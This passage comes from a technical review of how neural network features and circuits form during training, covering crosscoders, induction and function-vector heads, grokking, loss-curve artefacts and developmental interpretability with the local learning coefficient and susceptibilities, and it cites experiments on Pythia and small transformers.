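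RelIE measures the effects of whatever features the crosscoder has produced, so it doesn't solve this problem. In Pythia, Bayazit and colleagues list a detector for regular plural nouns as specific to the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens and a detector for plural nouns in technical writing as specific to the one at 286 billion. These may be different features, or a single feature that the crosscoder split in two. Similar decoder directions would suggest a split.

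Any label such as "new" or "shared" also depends on a cutoff that the researcher chooses. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that standard crosscoders don't make features exclusive to one model during training, and researchers judge exclusivity afterwards from the relative decoder norms. A sensible way to check whether an important feature was already present at the earlier checkpoint is to train a probe for it there, as Ge and colleagues did.

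### A different dictionary each time

Training one crosscoder on all the checkpoints matches features across time, but a second crosscoder trained from a new seed might still learn a partly different dictionary. Biderman and colleagues see this seed dependence as a limit on using autoencoders as stand-ins for the model. Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder from three seeds and got consistent reconstructions, but different sets of features can reconstruct the same activity equally well.

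Claims about whole populations of features are safer because they can be checked without matching individual features. Ge and colleagues trained new crosscoders on two more Pythia models that started from different seeds, and again found initialisation features that decay and emergent features that begin around step 1,000. They saw the same pattern with a different collection of text. Checking a claim about one feature, such as the preposition detector in Pythia, requires searching for its counterpart in a second dictionary.

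### Features in a network that has learned nothing

A more worrying objection is that automatic scores of feature interpretability are much the same for trained and random transformers, as Heap and co-authors argue in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). This is probably because, as with probes on untrained networks, random weights still give each token its own vector, so an autoencoder can easily find a feature that responds only to "century". Such a feature scores well because it is simple to describe, even though the network has learned nothing about centuries.

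If untrained networks also have readable features, then finding such features in a finished model isn't sufficient evidence of learning. Including the untrained checkpoint in the crosscoder provides a control for each feature. A feature with a large norm at step 0 came from the architecture and the random weights, while one whose norm is near zero at step 0 and large later probably formed during training. An analyst without checkpoints could build a random network of the same design and compare average scores, but couldn't tell which of the finished model's features were there at the start. Ge and colleagues found that most features in the first two layers of the smaller Pythia model exist from initialisation, so a study of only those layers would be the easiest to misread. The crosscoders of Bayazit and colleagues lack this control because their earliest checkpoint had already been trained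 on 128 million tokens.

The control has two weaknesses. A feature present at step 0 can still get its final form from training, since most directions change around step 1,000 and the model may represent the same information in a new way. Norms at step 0 also depend on how the researcher scales the activations. In a GPT-2 model, the vectors that mark each token's position are very large before training. Ge and colleagues scale every checkpoint's activations to the same average length, so these vectors shrink everything else, and the norms of the initialisation features peak later instead of at the start. Those norms were still above the threshold at the start, but a stricter threshold would have made the features look learned.

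## Watching circuits form, change and disappear

A crosscoder tracks features one at a time, but it doesn't show how one part of a network uses the output of another. A circuit is a set of connected parts, such as attention heads, that together carry out an identifiable computation. To follow a circuit through training, researchers work out what each part should do, score the network's parts on how well they do it at every checkpoint, and ablate the parts that score highest to see whether the network depends on them. Induction heads are the most studied example.

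### How an induction head works

Suppose a model has read "red kite flew red" and has to predict the next token. "Kite" followed "red" earlier, so it is a reasonable guess. Making that guess takes two attention heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The second, an induction head, attends to an earlier position that carries information about the current token.

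| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Match with the current token, "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | Nothing | No |
| 2 | kite | "The token before was red" | Yes |
| 3 | flew | "The token before was kite" | No |
| 4 | red | "The token before was flew" | Current position |

The induction head attends to position 2 and copies the token there, which raises the probability of "kite". The same rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for this, because the first head has to add its information before the second can use it.

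Researchers look for induction heads using random tokens, so that the model can't predict the next token from grammar or meaning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) give each model a string of 50 random tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measure how much of a head's attention goes to the token that followed it in the first copy. The average, between 0 and 1, is the head's induction score. Repeating the test at each checkpoint gives a curve of each head's score over training.

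### A sudden change in 34 models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic had already linked these heads to in-context learning in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion weights. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th.

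In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, a difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token. Induction heads formed in the same window. The ordinary one-layer models never formed them or gained much in-context learning.

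The change was large enough to leave a bump in the overall loss curve, which is unusual, since most new skills affect too few tokens to be visible there. Olsson and colleagues also compared the losses on individual tokens in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the change. The models became much better at completing the repeated surname "Dursley". They became worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", as expected of models that had started to copy earlier sequences, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

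The word "sudden" overstates how precisely the timing is known. Olsson and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps for the small models, but only about 15 checkpoints, at doubling intervals, for each full-scale model. In most of the full-scale models, two consecutive checkpoints came at about 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens, so the change in those models may have been gradual. Olsson and colleagues also concluded that no scheduled change in the training settings could explain the timing, but the learning rate of the small models was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, and their change came at about 1 to 3 billion.

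### Which evidence was only correlational

Olsson and colleagues rated the strength of their own evidence. The table gives their strongest argument for each claim. Attention-only models are transformers without MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token's vector separately.

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
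| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes mainly from ablations. From the start of the window to the end of training, removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning. The researchers also changed the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head, and in-context learning then appeared in one-layer models too. They had no ablations for the full-scale models, so the argument there relies on timing, on a few induction heads that also translate or match abstract patterns, and on the resemblance to small models.

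Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that a third factor could explain the timing. During this window, a model may learn to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. Some of those other mechanisms could be responsible for much of the in-context learning. They also considered their case stronger for the window than for the finished model, since the mechanism could change later while the difference in loss stayed at 0.4.

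### Heads that change their function

Yin and Steinhardt tested this in fully trained models and found that another kind of head, the function-vector head, matters more for learning a task from examples. If a prompt lists "hot, cold" and "big, small" and then "fast", these heads produce a vector that represents the task of giving the opposite. To find them, the researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then give the model prompts with the answers shuffled, replace the head's output with that average, and measure how much this helps the model produce the correct answer.

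One study compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. The researchers ablated up to 20% of the heads in each model by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the model on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads, and the gap grew with model size.

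Some heads score fairly high on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablation of induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this did no more damage than ablating random heads. Earlier studies may have credited induction heads with the effects of heads that score high on both measures.

Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss, gave a different result. In models with more than 345 million weights, ablating induction heads affected this measure more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models got larger. The two studies therefore disagree less than they seem to, because they use "in-context learning" to mean different things. A model can predict the later tokens of a long text better by copying repeated phrases, even if it cannot learn a task from ten examples.

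Yin and Steinhardt also measured both scores at eight checkpoints in seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. They also consider that these heads may perform both functions, and that their induction scores may fall because their attention is divided.

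In the finished models, function-vector heads still have higher induction scores than about 90 to 95% of all heads, which hints at this history. But heads that had learned both functions at once could have similarly high scores. The checkpoints show that induction came first, but not that the later mechanism needed it. Yin and Steinhardt ran their main ablations on finished models, so those results don't establish how much Pythia relied on induction heads to learn tasks at, for example, step 5,000. They propose removing induction heads during training as a test.

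In this study, the model continues to learn in context but uses different heads to do it, with a function-vector head working out the task from the examples in the prompt. Biderman and colleagues are therefore not quite right to summarise the study as finding that language models rely less on induction heads as they memorise each task in their weights.

### In-context learning that fades

In other experiments the ability itself disappeared. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on pictures of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labelled characters, then a ninth that the model had to label. The examples always included the ninth character's class, and each class kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from a matching example or memorise the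 label of every class.

The researchers used two tests to distinguish these strategies. In one, they gave the classes new labels at random, so only copying from the examples could work. In the other, none of the examples matched the ninth character, so only memory could work. Accuracy on the copying test rose, peaked and then declined, while the training loss continued to fall and accuracy on the memory test slowly increased. In an earlier study with the same settings, training had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so the decline did not appear. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

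An analyst with only the finished network could find that it had memorised the labels, but not that it had once copied them from the examples. Developers who monitored only the training loss would also miss the change.

Singh and colleagues suspect that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream. Models with wider streams kept the copying ability for longer. The extra width didn't consistently help when the training data allowed only copying, so reduced competition explains the result better than greater ability does. Penalising large weights, as weight decay does, stopped the copying ability from fading over the period they tested. With this penalty the models memorised few or no labels, which suggests that copying needs smaller weights than memorising does. The penalty helped when applied to the MLPs but not when applied only to the attention layers, which fits earlier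 evidence that MLPs store memorised information.

They didn't test language models. Fading took longer when there were more classes or when some classes were much more common than others, and natural language has both properties. This may be why they knew of no fading in large language models. Yin and Steinhardt found no sign of fading in Pythia, where accuracy on prompts with examples rose gradually until the end of training.

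### Gradual progress before a sudden jump

Singh and colleagues describe fading as the opposite of grokking, in which a network memorises its training data first and learns a general solution much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%.

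They analysed the trained network and found that it adds numbers by adding angles, as on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The sum is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle w × a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. It then combines the two inputs with standard identities such as

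cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, a wrong answer next to the correct one would score 0.998, making the two hard to tell apart. The network uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbour scores about −2. Removing any one of these frequencies from the network's outputs made the loss much worse, while keeping only these five reduced it by 70%.

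Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the five frequencies in the outputs. It falls as the network learns the algorithm.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they remove the five frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as it begins to rely on the algorithm.

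| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High and flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Continues to fall |

For about 8,000 epochs, the training and test losses hardly changed while the network replaced its memorised answers with the algorithm. The sudden improvement came during cleanup, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. Until then, the memorised part had presumably spoiled the network's answers to new pairs.

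The researchers could not have calculated these two measures during the original run, because they learned which five frequencies mattered only by analysing the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually work in this order, deriving a measure from the completed mechanism and then applying it to earlier checkpoints. With this approach, if the network had used a sixth frequency for a while and then dropped it, restricted loss would not have captured that frequency. Nanda and colleagues add that their measures are specific to one small task and can't predict when the jump will occur.

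The sum of the squared weights is a simpler measure that requires no knowledge of the algorithm. It began to fall during circuit formation, so someone watching the run could have seen that the network was changing long before the test loss dropped, although not how it was changing. The full explanation required the checkpoints as well as the finished network, because analysing the finished network revealed the algorithm, but cleanup had already removed most of the memorised solution that came before it.

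Weight decay seems to drive the process. With less of it, the network took much longer to generalise, and without any form of regularisation it didn't generalise at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits Varma and colleagues with a fuller account, in which weight decay favours the solution that produces the same outputs more efficiently. They also predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising when it continues training on too little data, and confirmed it by experiment.

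### The same algorithm with different heads

Language models learn many circuits at once, and researchers rarely know the algorithms behind them in detail. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used an automatic method to find circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". For each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections carried activity from an altered sentence in which Mary gives the drink.

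In the task with names, induction heads respond to the repeated name, name-mover heads copy the correct one, and copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the wrong one. Across models of different sizes, name-mover heads emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, during or just before the models learned the task. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, close to the timing Olsson and colleagues had found. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned the task soonest, while the larger ones, with 6.9 and 12 billion, learned it at about the same pace as the one with 160 million.

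Some heads later performed their function more weakly or stopped, yet the models remained good at the tasks. For example, successor heads respond to "11" by promoting "12". In a task that asks for a year later than a given one, these heads weakened after an early peak. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may be performing this function, each with more influence on the output. They conclude from the task with names that the overall algorithm tends to stay the same even when different heads carry it out. Circuits were more stable in larger models, although some changed substantially late in training.

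This is encouraging for anyone who studies only finished models, but the evidence is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The conclusion about the algorithm comes mainly from one task, and two of the four tasks rely mostly on MLPs, whose functions are harder to identify. The 80% threshold also means that a second mechanism responsible for less than a fifth of the performance could appear and disappear without being included in the circuit.

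This result is compatible with the crosscoder results of Bayazit and colleagues, who found that Pythia replaced many of the features it used for verb agreement while its accuracy stayed level. The two results describe the network at different levels of detail. "Find the name that appears only once and copy it" can remain an accurate description after every head involved has changed. Biderman and colleagues argue that explanations should use the level that remains stable, so a claim about one numbered neuron in one layer is usually too specific.

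### Ablating at every checkpoint

In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), Rivière and Trott ablated the heads that link an ambiguous word such as "lamb" to the word that clarifies it. They did this at each checkpoint, not only in the finished model. They measured performance in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, but searched for heads mainly in the two with 14 million and 410 million.

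Interpreting such a series takes some care. Suppose a model has to choose between two senses of a word, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Accuracy with the head ablated | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Middle | 75% | 55% | 20 |
| Late | 92% | 86% | 6 |

Despite the zero at the early checkpoint, the head may already have been attending to the right word. Later layers might not yet have been able to use the information, and ablation can't lower accuracy that is already at chance. The smaller drop at the late checkpoint could mean that the model depends less on the head or that other heads make up for its loss. Ablating several heads together helps to separate these possibilities. The middle row shows that the model once depended on the head, which a researcher with only the last row might miss.

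Biderman and colleagues also point out that the most important heads in Rivière and Trott's results were in different layers depending on the training seed, so a researcher has to identify the heads again in every run before ablating them.

### When a jump comes from the measure

The debate about sudden changes has mostly concerned emergent abilities, which seem to be absent from small models and appear abruptly in larger ones. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported such jumps on many benchmarks, though Nanda and colleagues point out that the models' loss fell smoothly with size. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied to Wei in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

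The same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of a single model. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only if all ten are correct. If the model gets each token right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. That rises to 11% when per-token accuracy is 80%, 35% when it is 90%, and 90% when it is 99%. As per-token accuracy improves steadily, the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Plotting the probability of the correct answer as well as the score would show the earlier progress.

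Induction heads and grokking pass this check, at least in part. When Olsson and colleagues measured how the loss varied with position throughout the text, instead of comparing only the 50th and 500th tokens, the change during training was still there. In grokking, the test loss drops sharply as accuracy rises, so the jump doesn't come from counting answers as right or wrong. The network's behaviour on new pairs changed quickly, though the circuit behind it had formed gradually.

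The scale of a graph also affects how sudden a change looks. A change between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of Pythia's training looks sudden on an ordinary axis, where it takes up 0.7% of the length, but it takes up about 6% of a logarithmic axis. The modes in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks can give a similar false impression of suddenness.

A smooth loss curve can also hide sudden changes. Suppose a model learns 50 equally sized groups of examples, each in a single jump that cuts that group's loss from 4 to 1. If the jumps come at equal intervals, the average loss falls by 3/50 = 0.06 each time, and the curve looks like a straight line. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that this happens often, and that the few visible jumps in a loss curve are only a small part of what a model learns abruptly.

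Splitting the loss by example isn't always enough, because one example can require several skills. Over a short stretch of training, the change in an example's loss is approximately

sum over directions of (slope of the loss in that direction × distance the weights moved in it)

Kangaslahti and colleagues introduce POLCA, a method that splits changes in an example's loss among a small set of directions in which the weights move during training. This can reveal improvements that are hard to see in the total loss. For example, if movement in one direction reduces the loss by 0.30 and movement in another raises it by 0.25, the total falls by only 0.05. POLCA then groups examples whose losses change in similar ways. On an arithmetic task and on English text, the groups corresponded to recognisable skills.

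Unlike the progress measures for grokking, POLCA doesn't require researchers to know the mechanism beforehand. They still have to interpret the groups afterwards. With many directions and examples, some groups will show a sharp drop by chance. A reasonable check is whether new examples of the same skill improve at the same checkpoint, and whether a similar group appears in a run with a different seed.

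## Dividing training into stages by the shape of the loss

Nanda and colleagues could measure their network's hidden progress only after they had worked out its algorithm. Developmental interpretability, a research programme that the group Timaeus set out in 2023, looks for signs of internal change without needing that knowledge. Its name comes from developmental biology, which explains an organism by following how it forms. Its working hypothesis is that networks build much of their internal structure in distinct stages, which researchers can see in the geometry of the loss around the current weights. The founders claim only that enough of what a network knows arises in stages to make them a useful way to organise research. They hoped to learn which checkpoints deserve close study, and eventually to warn developers when a model is acquiring a dangerous ability.

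### Two minima with different geometry

A network with only two weights, x and y, has a loss for every pair of values, so the loss forms a surface over a plane. If the loss is x² + y², it is zero only at (0, 0) and rises in every direction from there. If the loss is (xy)², it is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the weights can move along either axis without changing the loss. A minimum that allows such changes is called degenerate. A loss like this arises when one layer multiplies its input by x, the next multiplies the result by y, and the correct output is always zero.

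To compare the two minima, we can measure the area where the loss is at most a small tolerance ε, counting only weights between −1 and 1. This area is πε for x² + y² and 2√ε × (2 + log(1/ε)) for (xy)².

| Tolerance ε | Area for x² + y² | Area for (xy)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

Each time the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the first area also falls by a factor of 100, but the second falls only by a factor of about 6 or 7. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, describes this rate of shrinkage. For a very small tolerance,

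volume of low-loss weights ≈ c × ε^λ × log(1/ε)^(m − 1)

where c is a constant and m, called the multiplicity, is a whole number that matters much less than λ. The first loss has λ = 1 and m = 1, and the second has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A lower LLC means a more degenerate minimum.

In simple cases the LLC resembles a count of the weights in use. A weight that affects the loss through its square contributes 1/2, one that affects it through its fourth power contributes 1/4, and one that has no effect contributes nothing. A network with d weights therefore has an LLC of at most d/2. Steepness doesn't affect the LLC. If the loss is 100x² + 100y², the area is a hundred times smaller at every tolerance than for x² + y², but it shrinks at the same rate as the tolerance falls, so the LLC is still 1. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*,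 therefore advise against thinking of the LLC as the breadth of a basin.

### The theory behind the stages

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded. The theory concerns Bayesian learning, in which the learner doesn't settle on one set of weights. It assigns a probability to every possible set and updates these probabilities as data arrive. For a region of weights around a minimum, Watanabe's formula says approximately that

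free energy = n × loss + λ × log n

where n is the number of examples seen. The region with the lowest free energy receives nearly all the probability.

Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.45 and an LLC of 30. After 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 569 and 657, so the learner prefers the simpler region despite its higher loss. The preference switches at about 3,230 examples, and after 10,000 the free energies are about 5,092 and 4,776, so the learner prefers the more accurate region. If training by gradient descent behaves similarly, a network should pass through a series of solutions, with the loss falling and the LLC rising at each change.

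### Estimating the LLC of a checkpoint

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues use an estimator devised by Edmund Lau and co-authors, which samples weights near the checkpoint and records how much worse they are:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at the checkpoint)

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the sampler avoids weights with a high loss. Around a degenerate minimum, the sampler can move far without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

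1. Copy the checkpoint's weights, w*.
2. Calculate the slope of the loss on a small batch of data.
3. Change the weights by the rule: new w = w − (h/2) × [nβ × slope + γ × (w − w*)] + random noise. The noise has variance h, and γ sets the strength of a pull back towards the checkpoint.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, recording the loss each time.
5. Run several such chains, average the recorded losses and put the result into the formula.

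The estimator gives the right answer for x² + y². With nβ at 100 and no pull, the sampled values of x² and y² each average 0.005, so the average loss is 0.01 and the estimate is 100 × 0.01 = 1. For 100x² + 100y², the sampled weights stay closer to zero, but the average loss is again 0.01.

For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with batches of 100 sequences. They set nβ to 100 / log 100, or about 21.7. Estimating the LLC throughout training took about 200 hours of GPU time, compared with about 6 hours to train the model. For runs with other seeds, they used fewer chains, and the estimation took about 2 hours on a TPU.

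### Five stages in a small language model

The language model has two layers, eight attention heads per layer, no MLPs and about 3.4 million weights. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, though they mostly analysed every tenth checkpoint.

The study placed the boundaries between stages at plateaus in the LLC curve. A program smoothed the curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and marked the points where the slope was zero or reached a minimum very close to zero. Only after setting the boundaries did the study look for changes in the model's behaviour and structure that matched each stage. The changes in loss and LLC in the table come from the study's first version, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024).

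| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses positions and learns common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads develop |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning develop |
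| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found |

At the end of LM1, the model's loss was within 0.3 of the lowest possible for a table of two-token sequences. During LM2, removing the information about each token's position began to harm the model, though it had made no difference before. The model also became much better at finishing common sequences of three or four tokens. In LM4, which ran from about 0.9 to 1.7 billion tokens, two heads in the second layer became induction heads.

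LM3 is the best argument for using the LLC to divide training into stages. The loss falls by only 0.18 during this stage, and its curve has no obvious feature at either boundary, but the LLC curve changes direction. The first half of the induction circuit forms during LM3. The LLC falls over the same period, which is hard to explain because a network forming a circuit should presumably become more complex. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible, but they leave the question open.

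The stages divide the circuit's history less neatly than the table suggests. The heads that later formed the circuit began to read from and write to a common part of the residual stream in LM2, before their attention changed, so an LLC boundary doesn't mark when a circuit began.

Training runs with five different seeds had the same first four stages, and in three of those runs LM5 split into two. A one-layer model with about 3.1 million weights also began to use positions at step 900, when its predictions best matched two-token frequencies. But this was the second boundary on its LLC curve instead of the first, so stages with the same number may not correspond in different networks.

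### Collapse in a regression model

The other model is a transformer with MLPs and 51,717 weights. Each of its prompts lists up to eight inputs of four numbers each, and the answers to all but the last. The answers follow a linear rule, with some noise. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples to predict the missing answer. Hoogland and colleagues trained the model for 500,000 steps and estimated the LLC at 190 checkpoints.

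| Stage | Steps | LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | Rises | Answers close to zero whatever the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | Rises | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | Falls | Weights in the final normalisation step shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | Falls | The shrinking spreads to earlier normalisation steps |
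| LR5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | Not matched to a change | None found |

A model that ignores the examples does best by predicting zero, because the hidden rules average out to zero. Learning to predict zero first resembles the language model's reliance on the current token in LM1. The ends of LR1 and LR2 are easy to see in the loss, but the later boundaries are not.

In LR3 and LR4 the model became simpler while continuing to improve on typical prompts. The normalisation steps in a transformer rescale each vector, then multiply each coordinate by a learned weight and add a learned constant. In the regression model, many of these weights went to zero, so the model came to compute its answer from a few coordinates. Once a coordinate's weight is zero, the next layer's weights for that coordinate matter much less, and if its constant is also zero they have no effect. Similarly, in the two-weight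 loss (xy)², y has no effect once x is zero. Some attention heads also came to attend to fixed positions regardless of the input. Hoogland and colleagues think changes like these explain at least part of the fall in the LLC.

During LR3 and LR4, this simplification made the model worse at inferring the rule for inputs larger than it normally saw in training. It had handled such inputs better at earlier checkpoints, so an analyst who found this weakness in the finished model might wrongly suppose that it had never learned to handle them.

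The collapse happened without weight decay or any other explicit penalty on complexity. Free energy may explain it, since at equal loss a solution with a lower LLC has lower free energy. But an ideal Bayesian learner would have preferred the simpler solution from the start. Saxe and colleagues' linear theory doesn't explain the collapse either, because their networks learn progressively more complex approximations of the data. Hoogland and colleagues also note that their argument strictly requires the weights to reach exactly zero, and that they haven't shown that the collapse caused the LLC to fall.

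### What the curve leaves unexplained

A change in the LLC indicates that the number of ways to alter the weights without harming the loss has changed, but not what the network has learned. In the language model, the name "induction heads" for LM4 comes from attention tests that Olsson and colleagues had already designed. If researchers had known nothing about induction, they could have used the LLC to locate a change between steps 8,500 and 17,000, but they would have had to compare predictions, probe or ablate heads to find out what the network had learned.

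A rising LLC weakly suggests that the network is adding structure, and a falling one that it is discarding some, but LM3 shows that this inference is unreliable. Small developments may have no visible effect. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large ones, such as in-context learning, to produce plateaus.

They looked for matching changes after they knew the boundaries, so they could have found some matches by chance, since a network is always changing in many ways. The boundaries themselves are less likely to be due to chance because they recur across seeds, and the change at the end of LM1 is sharp in several measurements. The first version of the study also used principal component analysis to compare the models' outputs across checkpoints, and found turning points in the language model at about steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the ends of LM2 and LM4.

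The claims became more cautious over time. In the second title, degeneracy "drives" development. The journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), drops the verb and describes the findings as "suggestive evidence" of a link. The cautious wording is better because none of the experiments changed the degeneracy to see whether the structure changed with it.

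### One attention head at a time

A single LLC for the whole network doesn't identify which part is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) therefore uses two variations on the LLC, again in the language model with two attention-only layers. For the weight-refined LLC, the sampler changes only the weights of one component, such as an attention head. The data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of text.

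For example, suppose a network with two weights, x and y, has the loss (xy)², and that x is 0 and y is 1. If only x can change, the loss is x² and the LLC is 1/2. If only y can change, the loss stays at zero, so it doesn't constrain y, and the LLC is 0.

In the language model, the curves for different heads were similar at first and then diverged, with distinctive patterns for different types of head. Researchers can observe this differentiation without first deciding what each head does, but they still need attention tests to identify which curves belong to known types such as induction heads.

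### Susceptibilities

*Structural Inference* (2025) goes further and measures how each head responds to each individual token. Leaving out some details, the sampler changes one head's weights. For each sample, the researchers record the rise in the overall loss and the loss on one chosen token minus the overall loss. The susceptibility is

−(average of the products of these two numbers − product of their averages)

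Suppose, with invented numbers, that three samples raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and that the token's loss exceeds the overall loss by 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The average product is 0.08 and the product of the averages is 0.06. The susceptibility is the second minus the first, or −0.02. A negative value means that damaging the head harms this prediction more than most, which suggests that the head helps make it. If the token's figures were in reverse order, the susceptibility would be +0.02, which would suggest that the head works against the prediction.

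In a model with 16 heads, each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, so it can be treated as a point in 16 dimensions. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) plots these points for one language model at training steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. It uses UMAP, a method that flattens a cloud of points while trying to keep close neighbours together.

The cloud was long and thin throughout, with one direction accounting for 98.8% of the variation at step 900 and 95.2% at the end. A token's position along this direction reflected whether the heads as a whole favoured or suppressed it. Tokens that complete a repeated sequence were still mixed with the others at step 9,000 but had moved to one side by step 17,500, the end of LM4. Averages for these tokens had begun to change at about step 2,000, which fits the early signs of the induction circuit in LM2.

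Wang and colleagues also unexpectedly found that a group of spaces that follow other spaces had split off from the main cloud by step 9,000 and later rejoined it as a protruding "spacing fin". Points further out on the fin generally had more spaces before them. The researchers infer that the model learned to distinguish spaces by how many precede them, perhaps using many heads, but they don't know how. The split was still visible when they changed UMAP's main setting. Their tokeniser produces many separate space tokens, so another model might not have a fin.

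Runs with four different seeds arranged the tokens in much the same way, although the heads responsible differed between runs. UMAP can distort long distances and make uneven clouds look uniform, so the broad separation of groups is more trustworthy than the exact shape. Wang and colleagues therefore also report averages of the original susceptibilities, which don't depend on the plot.

### Clusters in a larger model

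In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities in the 14-million-weight Pythia model for 780,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text. They connected each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with many connections inside and few leading out. They found 510 clusters, including one for the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, one for word endings such as "'ve", and one for commas in lists of email addresses.

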